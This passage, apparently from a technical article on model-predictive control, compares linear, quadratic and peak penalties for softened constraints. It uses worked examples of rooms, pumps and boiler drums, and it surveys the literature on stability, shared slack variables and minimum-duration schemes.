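The corner argument rarely carries over to MPC, because the ordinary cost usually contains squared terms. Wu and colleagues themselves use the squared tracking error plus the squared changes in the control inputs. With these terms, the best plan can lie between corners, so it is no longer guaranteed to meet a certain number of limits exactly.

The warmest of the three separate rooms ended up 1.5 degrees over its limit under both the linear and the quadratic penalty. With ten copies of that room, both penalties leave every room 1.5 degrees over its limit, so neither result is sparse.

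The linear penalty still produces some sparsity in the violations when the cost is quadratic, since the mildest of the three rooms met its limit. But the designer can no longer predict from the shape of the penalty alone that there will be few violations.

### Successive time steps

In the fitting example the rows of the matrix are random, so a large residual in one row is a poor predictor of the residual in the next. But the physics of the plant connects slacks at successive time steps. If a room starts 7 degrees over its limit and the cooler can remove at most 2 degrees per step, the slacks are at least 5, 3 and 1 over the next three steps, and no penalty can confine the violation to a single step.

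The connection also changes how much an action reduces the total penalty. Suppose the room starts 3 degrees over the limit and keeps its heat until the cooler removes it. Cooling costs 5 per degree, the cooler still removes at most 2 degrees per step, and the computer plans three steps ahead. With a linear penalty of 2 per degree at each step, removing a degree at the first step lowers the slack at all three steps and reduces the penalty by 6. Removing it at the second step reduces the penalty by 4, and at the third by 2. The lowest-cost plan is therefore to cool by 2 degrees at the first step and then stop. This plan violates the limit at every step, with slacks (1, 1, 1), but its total cost is 16, against 17 for a plan with slacks (1, 0, 0).

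The room's actual temperature differs from the plan because the computer plans again at the next reading. The room is then 1 degree over, and the new plan again covers three steps. Removing the last degree now reduces the penalty by 6 and adds 5 for cooling, so the cooler removes it.

A quadratic penalty with a weight of 1 gives the same first plan. At the second reading, however, a little more cooling saves 2s at each of the three steps, or 6s in all, so the saving shrinks with the slack. The cooler stops when the slack reaches 0.83, where the saving has fallen to 5. At every later reading, further cooling is again not worth its cost.

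| Slack at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, either penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Actual record, linear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual record, quadratic | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The quadratic penalty leaves the room slightly too warm indefinitely, the same elective violation as in the pump example. Comparing only the first plans would have shown no difference between the penalties.

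### Stability

*Constraint handling and stability properties of model-predictive control* (de Oliveira and Biegler, 1994) is an early comparison of the penalties in MPC, based on how the controller responds to measurements. It begins with hard constraints. For a linear model, the optimal action is a linear function of the measurements as long as the same constraints stay active (hold with equality). The function changes whenever the set of active constraints changes. De Oliveira and Biegler found that active limits on outputs can add feedback terms to this function. With some sets of active constraints, the controlled plant becomes unstable no matter how the engineer tunes the controller.

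De Oliveira and Biegler proposed soft constraints as a remedy and compared quadratic, linear and peak penalties. The resulting control laws were very similar, so engineers could reuse their guidelines for tuning an unconstrained controller. With the linear penalty, the controller had the same stability characteristics as the unconstrained one, and they judged this penalty well suited to general use, even with nonlinear models. Richards also credits them with showing that linear and peak penalties can avoid unnecessary violations.

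The pump gives an idea of why the linear penalty behaves this way. Let r be the best pressure, which may vary, and keep the soft limit at 1 bar with a weight of 5:

- Without a limit the pressure is x = r, so it moves one for one with r.
- With a hard limit it stays at 1 bar for any r above 1, so it doesn't respond at all.
- With a linear penalty it is x = r − 2.5 whenever it exceeds the limit. It is lower by a constant amount but still moves one for one.
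- With a quadratic penalty it is x = (r + 5)/6 above the limit, so it moves only a sixth as much as r.

A linear penalty adds a constant slope to the objective, which shifts the optimum without changing how strongly it responds to r. A quadratic penalty adds curvature, which weakens the response. With a linear penalty, the response is as strong as in the unconstrained case only while the slack is positive. For r between 1 and 3.5, the slack is zero and the pump stays at exactly 1 bar, as it would with a hard limit.

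### Using both terms

Many controllers combine the two penalties. Frey, Baumgärtner and Diehl (2023) write in *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* that slack penalties typically have a linear term, a quadratic term or both. A combined penalty of ρ₁s + ρ₂s² has a marginal penalty of ρ₁ + 2ρ₂s.

In the pump example with r = 3, this gives a slack of (4 − ρ₁)/(2 + 2ρ₂) for linear weights below 4 and zero for weights of 4 or more. The linear weight alone determines whether there is an elective violation, and the quadratic weight reduces the size of any that occurs. With a linear weight of 3, adding a quadratic weight of 1 halves the slack from 0.5 to 0.25 bar.

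When violations are unavoidable, the quadratic term spreads the slack across constraints, while the linear term concentrates it. The hypothetical plant that needs 6 units of capacity shows the transition between these patterns, with the quadratic weight fixed at 1.

| Linear weight | Slacks (°C, bar, g) | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29, 0.86, 0.43 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.43, 0.79, 0.14 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.62, 0.58, 0 | 2 |
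| 8 or more | 2, 0, 0 | 1 |

When the two penalties are combined, the pattern of violations also depends on the size of the shortage. Under either penalty alone, doubling the shortage to 12 units doubled every slack. With a linear weight of 8 and a quadratic weight of 1, the same doubling changes the slacks from (2, 0, 0) to (3.38, 0.92, 0). As the shortage grows, it spreads from one limit to a second, which keeps the first violation smaller than it would otherwise be. A designer who considers large violations disproportionately harmful may want this, but the shortage at which the spreading begins depends on the ratio of the weights and on the units.

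### Smoothing the linear term

The linear penalty has a kink where the slack becomes positive, because its slope jumps from zero to ρ. Gradient-based solvers can't handle this kink directly, so the usual remedy is to add a slack variable with its own constraints, which makes the problem larger. Frey and colleagues note that a quadratic or Huber penalty needs no such variable, because its slope changes continuously. A designer can add it directly to the objective.

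Richards replaced the kink with a smooth curve instead. If e is the amount over the limit, negative when the plan is inside it, the smoothed penalty with weight ρ is

> (ρ/α) · log(1 + exp(αe)).

The sharpness α controls how closely the curve follows the original penalty. In a simulation of the vehicle-like system with a horizon of ten steps, Richards compared the smoothed penalty with slack variables, limiting the solver's iterations at each step. Both methods worked well with 10 iterations. With 8, the slack-variable method performed much worse, and with 7 or fewer it no longer converged. The smoothed method still worked well with 5. For similar performance, the simulation took just under 4 seconds with smoothing and about 12 with slack variables.

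The smoothing that gives this speed also makes the penalty inexact, as Richards acknowledges. At the limit, the slope of the smoothed penalty is only half the weight. For the pump with a weight of 5, the slope there is 2.5, which is below the shadow price of 4, so the pressure rises past the limit until the two are equal. The violation would be about 0.11 bar at the sharpness of 10 that Richards used, and about 0.01 bar at a sharpness of 100.

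Raising the weight doesn't restore the original behaviour. With a weight of 8, half the weight equals the shadow price and the pump runs at exactly 1 bar. With a weight of 10, it runs at about 0.96 bar because the smoothed penalty starts rising before the pressure reaches the limit. The controller then gives up some performance to avoid pressures that the operators allow. An exact penalty would keep the pump at 1 bar for every weight above 4.

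### Very large linear weights

Exactness requires a weight above every shadow price that might occur, so a linear term that is too small can lose exactness. But Wills and Heath (2004), in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, give an example in which a large linear term harms the behaviour of the controlled system.

A large weight can do harm by making the controller respond strongly to small errors. Suppose that opening a valve by one percentage point adds 1 to the objective and lowers a temperature by only 0.05 degrees. Lowering the temperature by one degree then adds 20. The controller leaves a small excess alone if the weight is below 20, but removes all of it if the weight is above 20. With the higher weight, a sensor that reads 0.2 degrees too high causes the controller to open the valve by 4 points unnecessarily.

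A large weight may also bring back the instability that de Oliveira and Biegler found with hard limits. As long as an exact penalty keeps the plan within its limits, it gives the same action as hard constraints would, even if that action destabilises the plant. The unconstrained controller's response returns only when a shadow price reaches its weight and the slack becomes positive. The larger the weight, the further the plant may have moved by then. This would explain why the linear penalty has good stability in de Oliveira and Biegler's analysis while Wills and Heath report harm, though neither result establishes the connection.

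Wills and Heath propose a two-stage method. The controller first checks whether any plan can satisfy all the constraints, then uses the answer in the optimisation that chooses the action. The designer therefore does not need one very large weight to separate forced violations from elective ones.

### The sampling interval

A sum of slacks depends on how often the controller samples. If a room is one degree over its limit for an hour, the slacks add up to 12 with five-minute sampling and 60 with one-minute sampling, so with the same weight, the penalty is five times as large at the faster rate.

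Whether this changes the plan depends on the other costs. If the ordinary cost is also a sum over samples, such as the squared distance from a target temperature, it grows in the same proportion and the balance stays roughly the same. A cost per unit of electricity doesn't grow. In the room that starts 3 degrees over its limit, removing a degree at the first step reduced the penalty by 6 over three steps. If the engineer halves the interval and keeps the weight at 2, the same period contains six steps and the reduction is 12. The first plan then continues cooling until the room meets its limit, even though the room, the cooler and the price of electricity haven't changed.

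Multiplying each slack by the length of its interval solves this. The total is then in degree-minutes and approximates the area between the temperature curve and the limit. The same correction works for a sum of squares. Frey and colleagues multiply the whole cost of each step by the length of its interval.

The correction is particularly important when the intervals within one plan differ in length. Frey and colleagues recommend short steps at the start, where the controller will apply the plan, and longer ones later, which extend the horizon without much more computation. Suppose the first five steps last one minute each and the later ones five minutes. Without the correction, being one degree over the limit for five minutes adds 5 to the total penalty near the start but only 1 later on. The penalty would then favor postponing violations solely because of the grid.

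### Violations between samples

Most methods of this kind enforce limits only at the sample times, as Frey and colleagues point out, so the plant can exceed a limit in between. For example, a room with a 25 °C limit could be at exactly 25 °C at two samples ten minutes apart and follow a parabolic arc between them, reaching 25.6 °C halfway. Both slacks are zero, so their total, sum of squares, peak and count are also zero, even though the area above the limit is 4 degree-minutes. Even an exact penalty does not prevent this, because it is exact only for the sampled problem.

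Shorter intervals reduce the error but require more computation. Frey and colleagues instead include the penalty for exceeding the constraint in the continuous cost and integrate it over each interval, using the intermediate points that the solver already computes to predict the motion. A violation between two samples then adds to the cost. In their test on a simulated pendulum on a cart, integrating the cost more accurately reduced the relative loss of performance by a factor of more than 10, while the computation took about 10% longer. The loss of performance reflects the overall cost of control, so this result doesn't isolate the effect on violations.

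Their method uses a quadratic penalty because it needs a continuous slope, so it has the same weakness as the pump example, where every finite weight left some elective violation. A linear penalty with slack variables at the samples can eliminate elective violations at those times, but it doesn't penalize an excess between them. For a limit that the plant may cross quickly, such as a pressure that spikes when a valve closes, missing the excess between samples could easily be the more serious problem.

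## Peak penalties and violations that last

A peak penalty depends only on the largest slack, so a plan that is 4 degrees over the limit at one step can be up to 4 degrees over at every other step for the same penalty. The rest of the objective determines what happens at those other steps, and because staying within a limit usually takes effort, the optimal plan often leaves the violation in place. The same effect appeared across the invented plant's three limits, which all had equal slacks under a peak penalty.

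The plant may not follow such a plan, because the controller replans at every reading. Depending on the plant, replanning can end the violation early or make it permanent.

### A plan that stops too early

Suppose a room is 6 degrees over its limit and keeps its heat until a cooler removes it. The cooler can remove up to 2 degrees per step. If the excess is x and the cooler removes u degrees, the excess at the next step is x − u. Engineers call such a plant an integrator because its state adds up all past inputs. The computer plans four steps ahead, minimizing the sum of 0.1 per degree removed and a penalty of 1 per degree of the largest predicted slack.

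The room will be at least 4 degrees over the limit at the first step, whatever the cooler does. Cooling by 2 degrees and then stopping gives slacks of (4, 4, 4, 4) and a total cost of 4.2. Cooling until the room meets its limit gives (4, 2, 0, 0), which has the same peak but needs 4 more degrees of cooling, for a total of 4.6. The computer therefore plans to leave the room 4 degrees over the limit.

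At the next reading, the room is at 4, and the computer calculates the peak from the new predictions only. One more step of full cooling now lowers the peak from 4 to 2, so the step is worth its cost.

| Reading | Excess now | New plan | Planned peak | Largest slack so far after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |

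The actual slacks are 4, 2 and 0. The cooler can't make them any smaller, and a linear penalty with the same weight would give the same slacks. An engineer who looked only at the first plan would expect a permanent violation that never happens.

The plan changes because dropping past slacks affects a maximum differently from a sum. Under a linear penalty, a past slack adds the same amount to every plan still available, so leaving it out doesn't change which plan is best. The plan can still change because the horizon moves forward, as it did for the room that started 3 degrees over. Under a peak penalty, smaller slacks that follow a large early one don't add to the penalty. Once the large one has passed, the penalty depends on the largest of those that remain.

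The peak penalty's good results depend on excluding past violations from the maximum. If the programmer includes the measured excess of 6 degrees, the peak is 6 for every plan. Cooling is then penalized without lowering the peak, so the room stays 6 degrees over the limit permanently. If the computer instead starts counting at the first step and carries the largest slack forward, the room stops cooling at 4 degrees over. A safety penalty on the largest slack in a learning agent's whole episode also carries past violations forward.

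### Delays

Dead time, the delay between an action and its effect, can cause the same problem without any programming mistake. Suppose the cooler in the same room takes one extra step to start working. The first predicted slack is then 6 whatever the computer does, so the peak is 6 for every plan and the cooler stays off. The same thing happens at every later reading, so the room stays 6 degrees over its limit even though the cooler works.

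Leaving the first predicted step out of the maximum solves this. The computer then compares only slacks it can influence, and the record is 6, 4, 2, 0.

In industrial controllers, a setting called the window parameter fixes the first predicted step at which an output's limit applies, so the limit can be left off earlier steps that no control action can reach. *Assessment of Input-Output Dead Times Impact on Tuning Procedures and Grouping Policies* (Pepe and Zanoli, 2025) gives a method for calculating the smallest effective value of this parameter from the dead times, and reports that using dead times in the design improved the controller in simulations with simple delayed models. An engineer can get a similar effect by loosening the limit at those steps, since MathWorks' *time varying weights and constraints* allows a different bound at each predicted step.

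### A longer horizon can weaken the penalty

Replanning helped with the room because each step of cooling lowered all later temperatures, but it doesn't help when the plant needs the same effort again at every step.

Suppose an electronics cabinet holds so little heat that its temperature depends only on the current cooling. Without cooling, it is 1 degree over its limit, and removing that degree adds 5 to the objective at each step. A linear penalty of 6 per degree keeps the cabinet within its limit for any planning horizon, because each step of cooling adds 5 to the objective but avoids a penalty of 6.

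A peak penalty of 6 has the same effect if the computer plans one step ahead. If it plans two steps ahead, cooling at both steps adds 10 to the objective and removes a penalty of only 6. Cooling at just one step removes none of the penalty, because the other step still sets the peak. The computer therefore leaves the cooling off, and does the same at every later reading. The violation lasts as long as the heat does, even though cooling could prevent it.

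A peak penalty is guaranteed to prevent elective violations only if its weight exceeds the sum of the shadow prices that the limit would have across all steps if it were a hard constraint. For the cabinet, this requires a weight above 10 for two steps and above 50 for ten. With a linear penalty, any weight above 5 is enough, regardless of the horizon's length. An engineer who lengthens the horizon to improve the predictions may therefore also have to raise the peak weight, or the controller will allow violations that it used to prevent.

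### Plants that first move the wrong way

Some plants have an inverse response, meaning the output first moves the wrong way after a correction. A standard example is the water level in a boiler drum. Adding cold feedwater to raise a low level collapses some of the steam bubbles below the surface, so the level falls further before it rises.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the level will be 4 cm below its lower limit at the next step and 3 cm below at every step after that. The controller can add extra feedwater once, which lowers the level by 1 cm at the following step and from then on leaves it 3 cm higher than it would have been. The peak penalty is 1 per centimetre, and the controller plans four steps ahead. A small ordinary penalty of 0.01 per centimetre of slack at each step favours plans that restore the level.

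| When to add water | Slacks (cm) | Peak | Total | Peak with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | **5** | **5** |
| One step later | 4, 4, 0, 0 | **4** | 8 | 8 |
| Two steps later | 4, 3, 4, 0 | **4** | 11 | 16 |
| Three steps later | 4, 3, 3, 4 | **4** | 14 | 32 |
| Never | 4, 3, 3, 3 | **4** | 13 | 24 |

Adding water now would raise the peak to 5 cm, so the computer plans to wait one step. The level will be 4 cm low at the first step even if it waits, so the temporary drop to 4 cm low at the second step doesn't raise the peak.

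By the second reading, the first step has passed. Leaving the level alone now gives a peak violation of 3 cm, while adding water at once gives a peak of 4 cm. Waiting again would only delay the drop to 4 cm. A smaller addition doesn't help either, because any addition first lowers the level to more than 3 cm below the limit before raising it. The controller therefore drops its plan to add water and leaves the level 3 cm too low. It does the same at every later reading.

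Unlike the room, where a poor plan led to a good outcome, the boiler has a good first plan and a poor outcome. The first plan would have restored the water level in three steps, but replanning cancels the correction each time it is due. Linear and quadratic penalties both avoid this, because adding water immediately gives the smallest total violation and the smallest sum of squared violations.

### Weights that change along the horizon

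One remedy is to keep the peak penalty but give each predicted step its own weight. The penalty then depends on the largest weighted slack, max wᵢsᵢ. The last column of the table uses weights that double from one step to the next. A slack of 3 cm at the fourth step now counts as 24, so the controller adds water at once instead of leaving the level alone. The level is 5 cm low at the first step and back at its limit at the second, as planned.

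If each weight is only 20% higher than the one before, adding water now gives a largest weighted slack of 5 and waiting one step gives 4.8, so the controller plans to wait. At the second reading, adding water at once gives 4 and never adding it gives about 5.2, so this time the controller adds the water as planned. The resulting slacks are (4, 4, 0). Both sets of weights make the plan and the outcome agree, but the designer still has to choose between a deeper violation lasting one step and a shallower one lasting two.

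In *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights*, Hovd and Braatz (2004) proposed this kind of weighting for plants with inverse response. They illustrated it with two plants, each with several inputs and outputs and a nonminimum-phase transmission zero, the multivariable counterpart of the boiler's behaviour. In such plants, the wrong-way movement may appear only when several inputs move together, so an engineer who tests the inputs one by one can miss it.

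In both plants, suitably designed weights made the predicted path match the plant's actual path and reduced the violations of the output limits. Hovd and Braatz found that time-dependent weights improve control when the controller penalises violations of state and output limits, and give much better control when it penalises the worst violation. This fits the boiler example, where the controller cancelled its own correction only under the peak penalty.

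The evidence comes from plants chosen because they have an inverse response, so it provides little information about plants without one. In the room that started 6 degrees over, doubling the weights changes the first plan from (4, 4, 4, 4) to (4, 2, 1, 0.5), which is much closer to the actual slacks. Those are still 4, 2 and 0, because the cooler was already running at full capacity.

Whether a change reduces violations also depends on how they are measured. For the boiler, doubling the weights cuts the total over four steps from 13 to 5 but raises the peak from 4 to 5 cm. If the boiler shuts down at 4.5 cm below the limit, the constant weights are safer, even though they leave the level permanently low.

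### One slack for many limits

Control software often uses a peak penalty because it needs only one shared slack, which makes the optimisation smaller.

The documentation for the 2026 version of a widely used toolbox, MathWorks' *QP Optimization Problem for Linear MPC*, describes a single slack variable that covers every predicted step and every softened limit on the plant's inputs and outputs. For an upper limit on one output, the constraint is

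> y(i)/c ≤ y_max(i)/c + ε·V(i).

Here y(i) is the predicted output at step i, y_max(i) is its limit, c is a scale factor that removes the units, and V(i) sets how soft the limit is at that step. Every constraint uses the same slack ε, so ε must be at least as large as the biggest excess over the limit, after each excess is divided by c and V(i). The controller adds ρε² to its objective.

MathWorks calls V the ECR value, for "equal concern for relaxation". A value of zero makes the limit hard, and a larger value makes it softer. According to MathWorks' *specifying constraints*, limits on outputs and on changes to the inputs are soft by default, which avoids infeasibility but can make the controller perform poorly.

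In MathWorks' *MPC* forum thread, a user objected in 2020 that a violation lasting several steps should be penalized more than one lasting a single step. Kyle Rawding replied in 2021 that the company had chosen the shared slack to save computation. Two outputs with one soft limit each over 10 steps have 20 soft constraints, so separate slacks would add 20 variables, whereas the shared slack adds one. He acknowledged that the drawback is a focus on the worst violation.

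The saving can be large compared with the rest of the problem. If the controller has one input and can change it at each of the 10 steps, the optimisation has 11 variables with a shared slack and 30 with separate ones. Many controllers hold the input constant after the first few changes, and with only two changes the totals are 3 and 22.

The toolbox squares ε, so its penalty can leave a small elective violation, as other quadratic penalties do. With a squared peak penalty of weight 1, the room that starts 6 degrees over has actual slacks of 4, 2 and then 0.05 at every later step. At 0.05 degrees, the saving from further cooling equals its cost of 0.1 per degree.

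An engineer can use the shared slack and still penalise late violations more heavily than early ones by choosing softness values that decrease over time. Dividing a slack by V(i) multiplies it by 1/V(i), so values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give the weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 that restored the boiler's level. Squaring the weighted slacks doesn't change which plan has the smallest maximum.

### Grouping outputs and steps

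A shared slack can link otherwise unrelated outputs. Suppose a controller has soft limits on a temperature and a pressure, with scale factors of 10 °C and 5 bar, and both limits have a softness of 1. If a disturbance forces the temperature 2 °C over its limit, the slack ε is 0.2. The pressure can then exceed its limit by 0.2 × 5 = 1 bar without any further penalty, so the controller will allow this avoidable violation if it improves the rest of the objective even slightly.

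The engineer might protect the pressure by lowering its softness to 0.1. The same temperature disturbance then lets the pressure exceed its limit by only 0.1 bar without adding to the penalty. But if a disturbance forces the pressure 1 bar over its limit, ε rises to 10, and the temperature can exceed its own limit by as much as 20 °C without adding to the penalty. Tightening the pressure limit therefore makes the temperature limit much looser whenever the pressure limit is violated.

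A separate slack for each output prevents this and adds only one more variable here. Many groupings are possible between one slack for everything and one slack per constraint, and Pepe and Zanoli note that engineers often have to define a grouping policy to limit the number of variables.

Steps can also be grouped, and where the groups are divided matters as much as how many there are. The table uses the earlier example of the room that starts 6 degrees over the limit, with a linear penalty of 1 per degree on each group's slack.

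| Steps that share a slack | Slack variables | First plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 1 alone; 2 to 4 | 2 | 4, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 2 | 4, 2, 0, 0 |
| None | 4 | 4, 2, 0, 0 |

Both middle rows use two variables, but only the second of them gives the same plan as four separate slacks. To avoid any penalty in the second group, the room has to be within its limit by step 3, which takes full cooling at all three steps.

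Dead times give another reason to choose the groups carefully. If the temperature responds to the valve at once and the pressure only after five steps, the controller cannot correct a pressure violation in the first five steps. With a shared slack, that violation would let the temperature exceed its limit without adding to the penalty, although the controller could have corrected the temperature immediately.

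The best grouping may also change while the plant is running. Operators can remove an output from the controller, for example when the output's sensor fails, or remove an input. Pepe and Zanoli therefore adapt their tuning and grouping methods to the inputs and outputs in use at each reading.

Faster solvers reduce the need to share slack variables. *Efficient solvers for soft constrained MPC* reports that adding a variable for every slack lengthens the solution time considerably, and it adapts two common types of solver to handle soft constraints with about as much computation as the problem without them. Where such a solver is available, computing time is no longer a strong reason to give a long violation the same penalty as a short one.

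### Peaks and stability

Peak penalties also help in proving stability. Because a controller plans over a finite horizon, a proof that the plant will settle down usually needs a terminal penalty, which accounts for everything after the last planned step. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) cites an earlier design that penalises the largest violation over the whole infinite future. This design ensures stability from any starting state for linear plants that are stable without control. Another design penalises the violation at each step instead, but its terminal penalty makes the computation more complex.

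Köhler and Zeilinger object that such designs perform much worse than necessary under normal conditions, because their terminal penalties assume that the plant has no control after the horizon. For example, suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step without control, and the cost is the sum of its squares. A deviation of 1 at the end of the horizon then adds 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. If the real controller would remove it after one step with little control effort, the true cost is about 1. The overestimate makes the controller use too much effort to remove small deviations before the horizon ends.

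Their alternative plans from an imaginary starting state from which the plant could satisfy every limit, so the individual limits have no slack. The controller chooses this state along with the plan, penalizes its distance from the measured state, and applies the first action of the plan to the real plant. If the weight on the distance is large enough, the controller behaves almost exactly like one with hard limits whenever those limits have a solution. After a large disturbance, the method relies on the plant's own stability to close the gap between the real state and the imaginary one.

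Köhler and Zeilinger prove a bound on the accumulated violation that depends on the size of the disturbances. Limiting only the peak doesn't bound the accumulated violation, because a violation of at most 3 cm can still go on forever. They report benefits over existing soft-constrained designs in numerical examples. They don't claim that the method keeps the plant within its limits, and they consider robust MPC, which plans for every disturbance up to a known size, better suited to safety-critical uses where no violation is tolerable.

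## Minimum-duration schemes and the trade between size and time

A controller with a peak penalty may allow a small violation that never ends. Minimum-duration schemes instead start by finding the earliest step after which the plan can stay within every limit. They account for the size of the violation only afterwards, if at all.

### Dropping the limits for the shortest possible time

Rawlings and Muske (1993) included such a scheme in their controller in *The Stability of Constrained Receding Horizon Control*. Afonso and Galvão give an algorithm of this type:

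1. Solve the planning problem with every limit in force. If it has a solution, use it.
2. Otherwise, remove the limits on the plant's state, such as temperatures and levels, but keep the physical limits on the inputs. Solve again, and note the step from which the plan stays within all the removed limits.
3. Restore the limits from one step earlier and solve again. Keep moving the starting step earlier until the problem has no solution.
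4. Use the last plan that the solver found.

The search is easy because a plan that meets the limits from step 5 onwards also meets them from step 6 onwards. With a horizon of 40 steps, a binary search requires solving the problem at most six times.

Before the starting step, the removed limits have no influence on the plan, so the plan can break them even when this doesn't help. In Afonso and Galvão's test case, a vehicle moving without friction starts at rest at position 1.5 and should be within 0.5 of the origin. Its speed limit is 0.1 per step, and it can change its speed by at most 0.01 per step. Even at full acceleration all the way, it can't reach 0.5 before step 15. But it also gets there at step 15 if it accelerates for 10 steps, reaches the speed limit and coasts. So if the controller can choose the acceleration freely at every step, breaking the speed limit doesn't get the vehicle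 there any sooner. The algorithm still removes the speed limit together with the position limit, so it doesn't favor the plan that obeys the speed limit.

A late violation causes a similar problem. Suppose a tank is over its limit at step 1, and a scheduled discharge will force it over again at step 6. The limit can hold permanently only from step 7, so the scheme also drops it at steps 2 to 5, when the controller could have respected it.

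### Why a shorter violation can be a larger one

In many plants, the control action that ends a violation soonest also keeps it smallest. This was true of the room that started 6 degrees over its limit, because full cooling gave the lowest possible slack at every step. *Tutorial* (Rawlings, 1999), an introduction to MPC for practising engineers, identifies plants with inverse response as a case where shortening the violation conflicts with keeping it small.

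Take the boiler drum again, this time with too much water. Cutting the flow of cold feedwater lets the steam bubbles expand, so the level rises before it falls. In a simplified model with invented numbers, let d be the excess water, measured as the number of centimetres by which the level would stay over its limit if the amount of water didn't change. Removing one centimetre's worth of water raises the level by 1 cm at the same step. The slack at that step is therefore

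> s = d_before + (d_before − d_after) = 2·d_before − d_after,

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the excess d starts at 3 cm. The only way to bring the level down to its limit at once is to add 3 cm of cold water, which shrinks the bubbles but raises the excess to 6 cm. Holding the level there for another step takes 6 cm more and doubles the excess again, so some violation is unavoidable. The controller can remove all 3 cm at once, with a slack of 6 cm for one step, or remove 1 cm and then 2 cm, with a slack of 4 cm for two steps.

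The formula gives the exact terms of this trade. Rearranged, it says that the excess water at the start of a step is half the slack plus half the excess that remains. Applying this to each step in turn, until no excess is left, gives

> s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/8 + … = 3.

Delaying a centimetre of slack by one step halves how much of the original problem it removes. Equal slack at each of n steps must be 3/(1 − 1/2ⁿ) centimetres, which is the smallest possible peak for that duration.

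| Steps in violation | Slack at each step (cm) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| No end | 3 | no bound |

Allowing a second step lowers the peak by 2 cm, while a fourth lowers it by less than 0.25 cm. A controller that targets a level below the limit needs slightly more slack than the table shows. When the level is steady at its limit, removing any more water would push it over again.

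While the controller holds the level at its limit, the excess water doubles at every step. Control engineers call this growth factor of 2 the plant's unstable zero. A factor closer to 1 worsens the conflict between size and time. If removing one centimetre's worth of water raised the level by 10 cm instead of 1 cm, the factor would be 1.1. Clearing the same 3 cm in one step would then take 33 cm of slack, and clearing it in ten steps would still take 4.9 cm at each step.

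The first example in Rawlings is a plant with two states and an unstable zero at 2. From the same starting point, a controller that minimised the duration of the violation produced a large peak, and one that minimised the peak produced a long violation. Rawlings attributes this trade-off to the unstable zero and concludes that no controller design can avoid it.

Rawlings also plotted the smallest peak violation for each duration, with one curve for each of several starting states. These are Pareto curves, on which one measure can improve only if the other gets worse. No controller can reach a point below the curve, and a point above it means a violation that is larger or longer than necessary. The drum's table gives points on one such curve, and a drum with 6 cm of excess water would have a curve twice as high. Rawlings leaves the user to decide where on the curve the plant should operate.

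### Limiting the size

The controller in Scokaert and Rawlings's *Feasibility Issues in Linear Model Predictive Control* (1999) still finds the shortest duration first. It then chooses, among the plans with that duration, one with the smallest peak. Afonso and Galvão credit this second stage with avoiding unnecessarily large peaks.

Suppose the water level in the drum can fall by at most 2 cm per step, so lowering it by 3 cm takes at least two steps. Suppose also that the operators want the level 1 cm below its limit, and that the ordinary cost is lower the sooner the level reaches this target.

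- If the controller only drops the limit for two steps, it removes 2 cm of water each time, and the slacks are (5, 3).
- If it also minimises the peak, it removes 1 cm and then 2 cm, and the slacks are (4, 4).

The first plan is worse than necessary by any measure of size. Removing 2 cm and then 1 cm gives (5, 2), which takes just as long and has a smaller slack at the second step. The second stage eliminates this kind of waste, but it can't lower the peak below 4 cm because that would take a third step. An operator who thinks saving one step doesn't justify a 4 cm peak needs a different remedy.

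The designer can put a hard cap on the slack. With a cap of 3.5 cm, the shortest permitted violation lasts three steps. With a cap of 2.9 cm, the problem again has no solution, because the excess water would grow at every step. A cap is therefore safe only if the designer knows how large the forced violations can be. The refinery model of Vada and colleagues has such caps. The temperature of the vapour at the top of the column should stay between 106.5 and 107.5 °C. The controller may violate this band, but not an outer band from 106 to 108 °C.

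The designer can also add a penalty for each step in violation to the peak violation. If each step counts as much as 1 cm of peak, two steps are best for the drum, with a combined score of 4 + 2 = 6. At 0.5 cm per step, three steps are best, with a score of 3.43 + 1.5 = 4.93. This method needs only one optimisation for each duration, and it makes explicit how the designer weighs duration against peak size.

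### Ranking the steps from last to first

Vada and colleagues take a third approach. Their strict order of priority between different limits can also apply to one limit at different times, and they give later steps priority over earlier ones. The order is lexicographic, like that of words in a dictionary. The comparison of two plans starts at the last step of the horizon and moves backward until their slacks differ. The plan with the smaller slack at that step is better, regardless of the slacks at earlier steps.

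For the drum with its limit of 2 cm per step, the plans over three steps read as follows in reverse:

- (0, 2, 5) for removing 2 cm and then 1 cm;
- (0, 4, 4) for removing 1 cm and then 2 cm;
- (3.43, 3.43, 3.43) for the three-step plan.

The ranking clears violations from the end of the horizon backwards, so it finds the shortest duration without a separate search. It then makes the slack at the last violated step as small as possible, even if an earlier slack has to grow. It would put plan A first among the four recovery plans for the overheated room, despite the peak of 7 degrees. In the tank with the scheduled discharge, it would still remove the avoidable violations at steps 2 to 5. Hovd and Braatz use time-dependent weights to express a milder preference for early recovery.

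The obvious way to find the lexicographic minimum is to minimise the last slack, fix it at that value, then minimise the one before it, and so on. This takes one optimisation per rank at every reading. Vada and colleagues replace the sequence with a single linear program that minimises a weighted sum of the slacks.

A finite weight is enough to give one slack strict priority over another. It only has to exceed the rate at which the plant can exchange one slack for the other. In the drum, removing an extra centimetre of water at the first step raises the first slack by 1 cm and lowers the second by 2 cm, so the second slack takes priority as long as its weight is more than half the weight of the first. Equal weights meet this condition, so an ordinary linear penalty already gives (5, 2).

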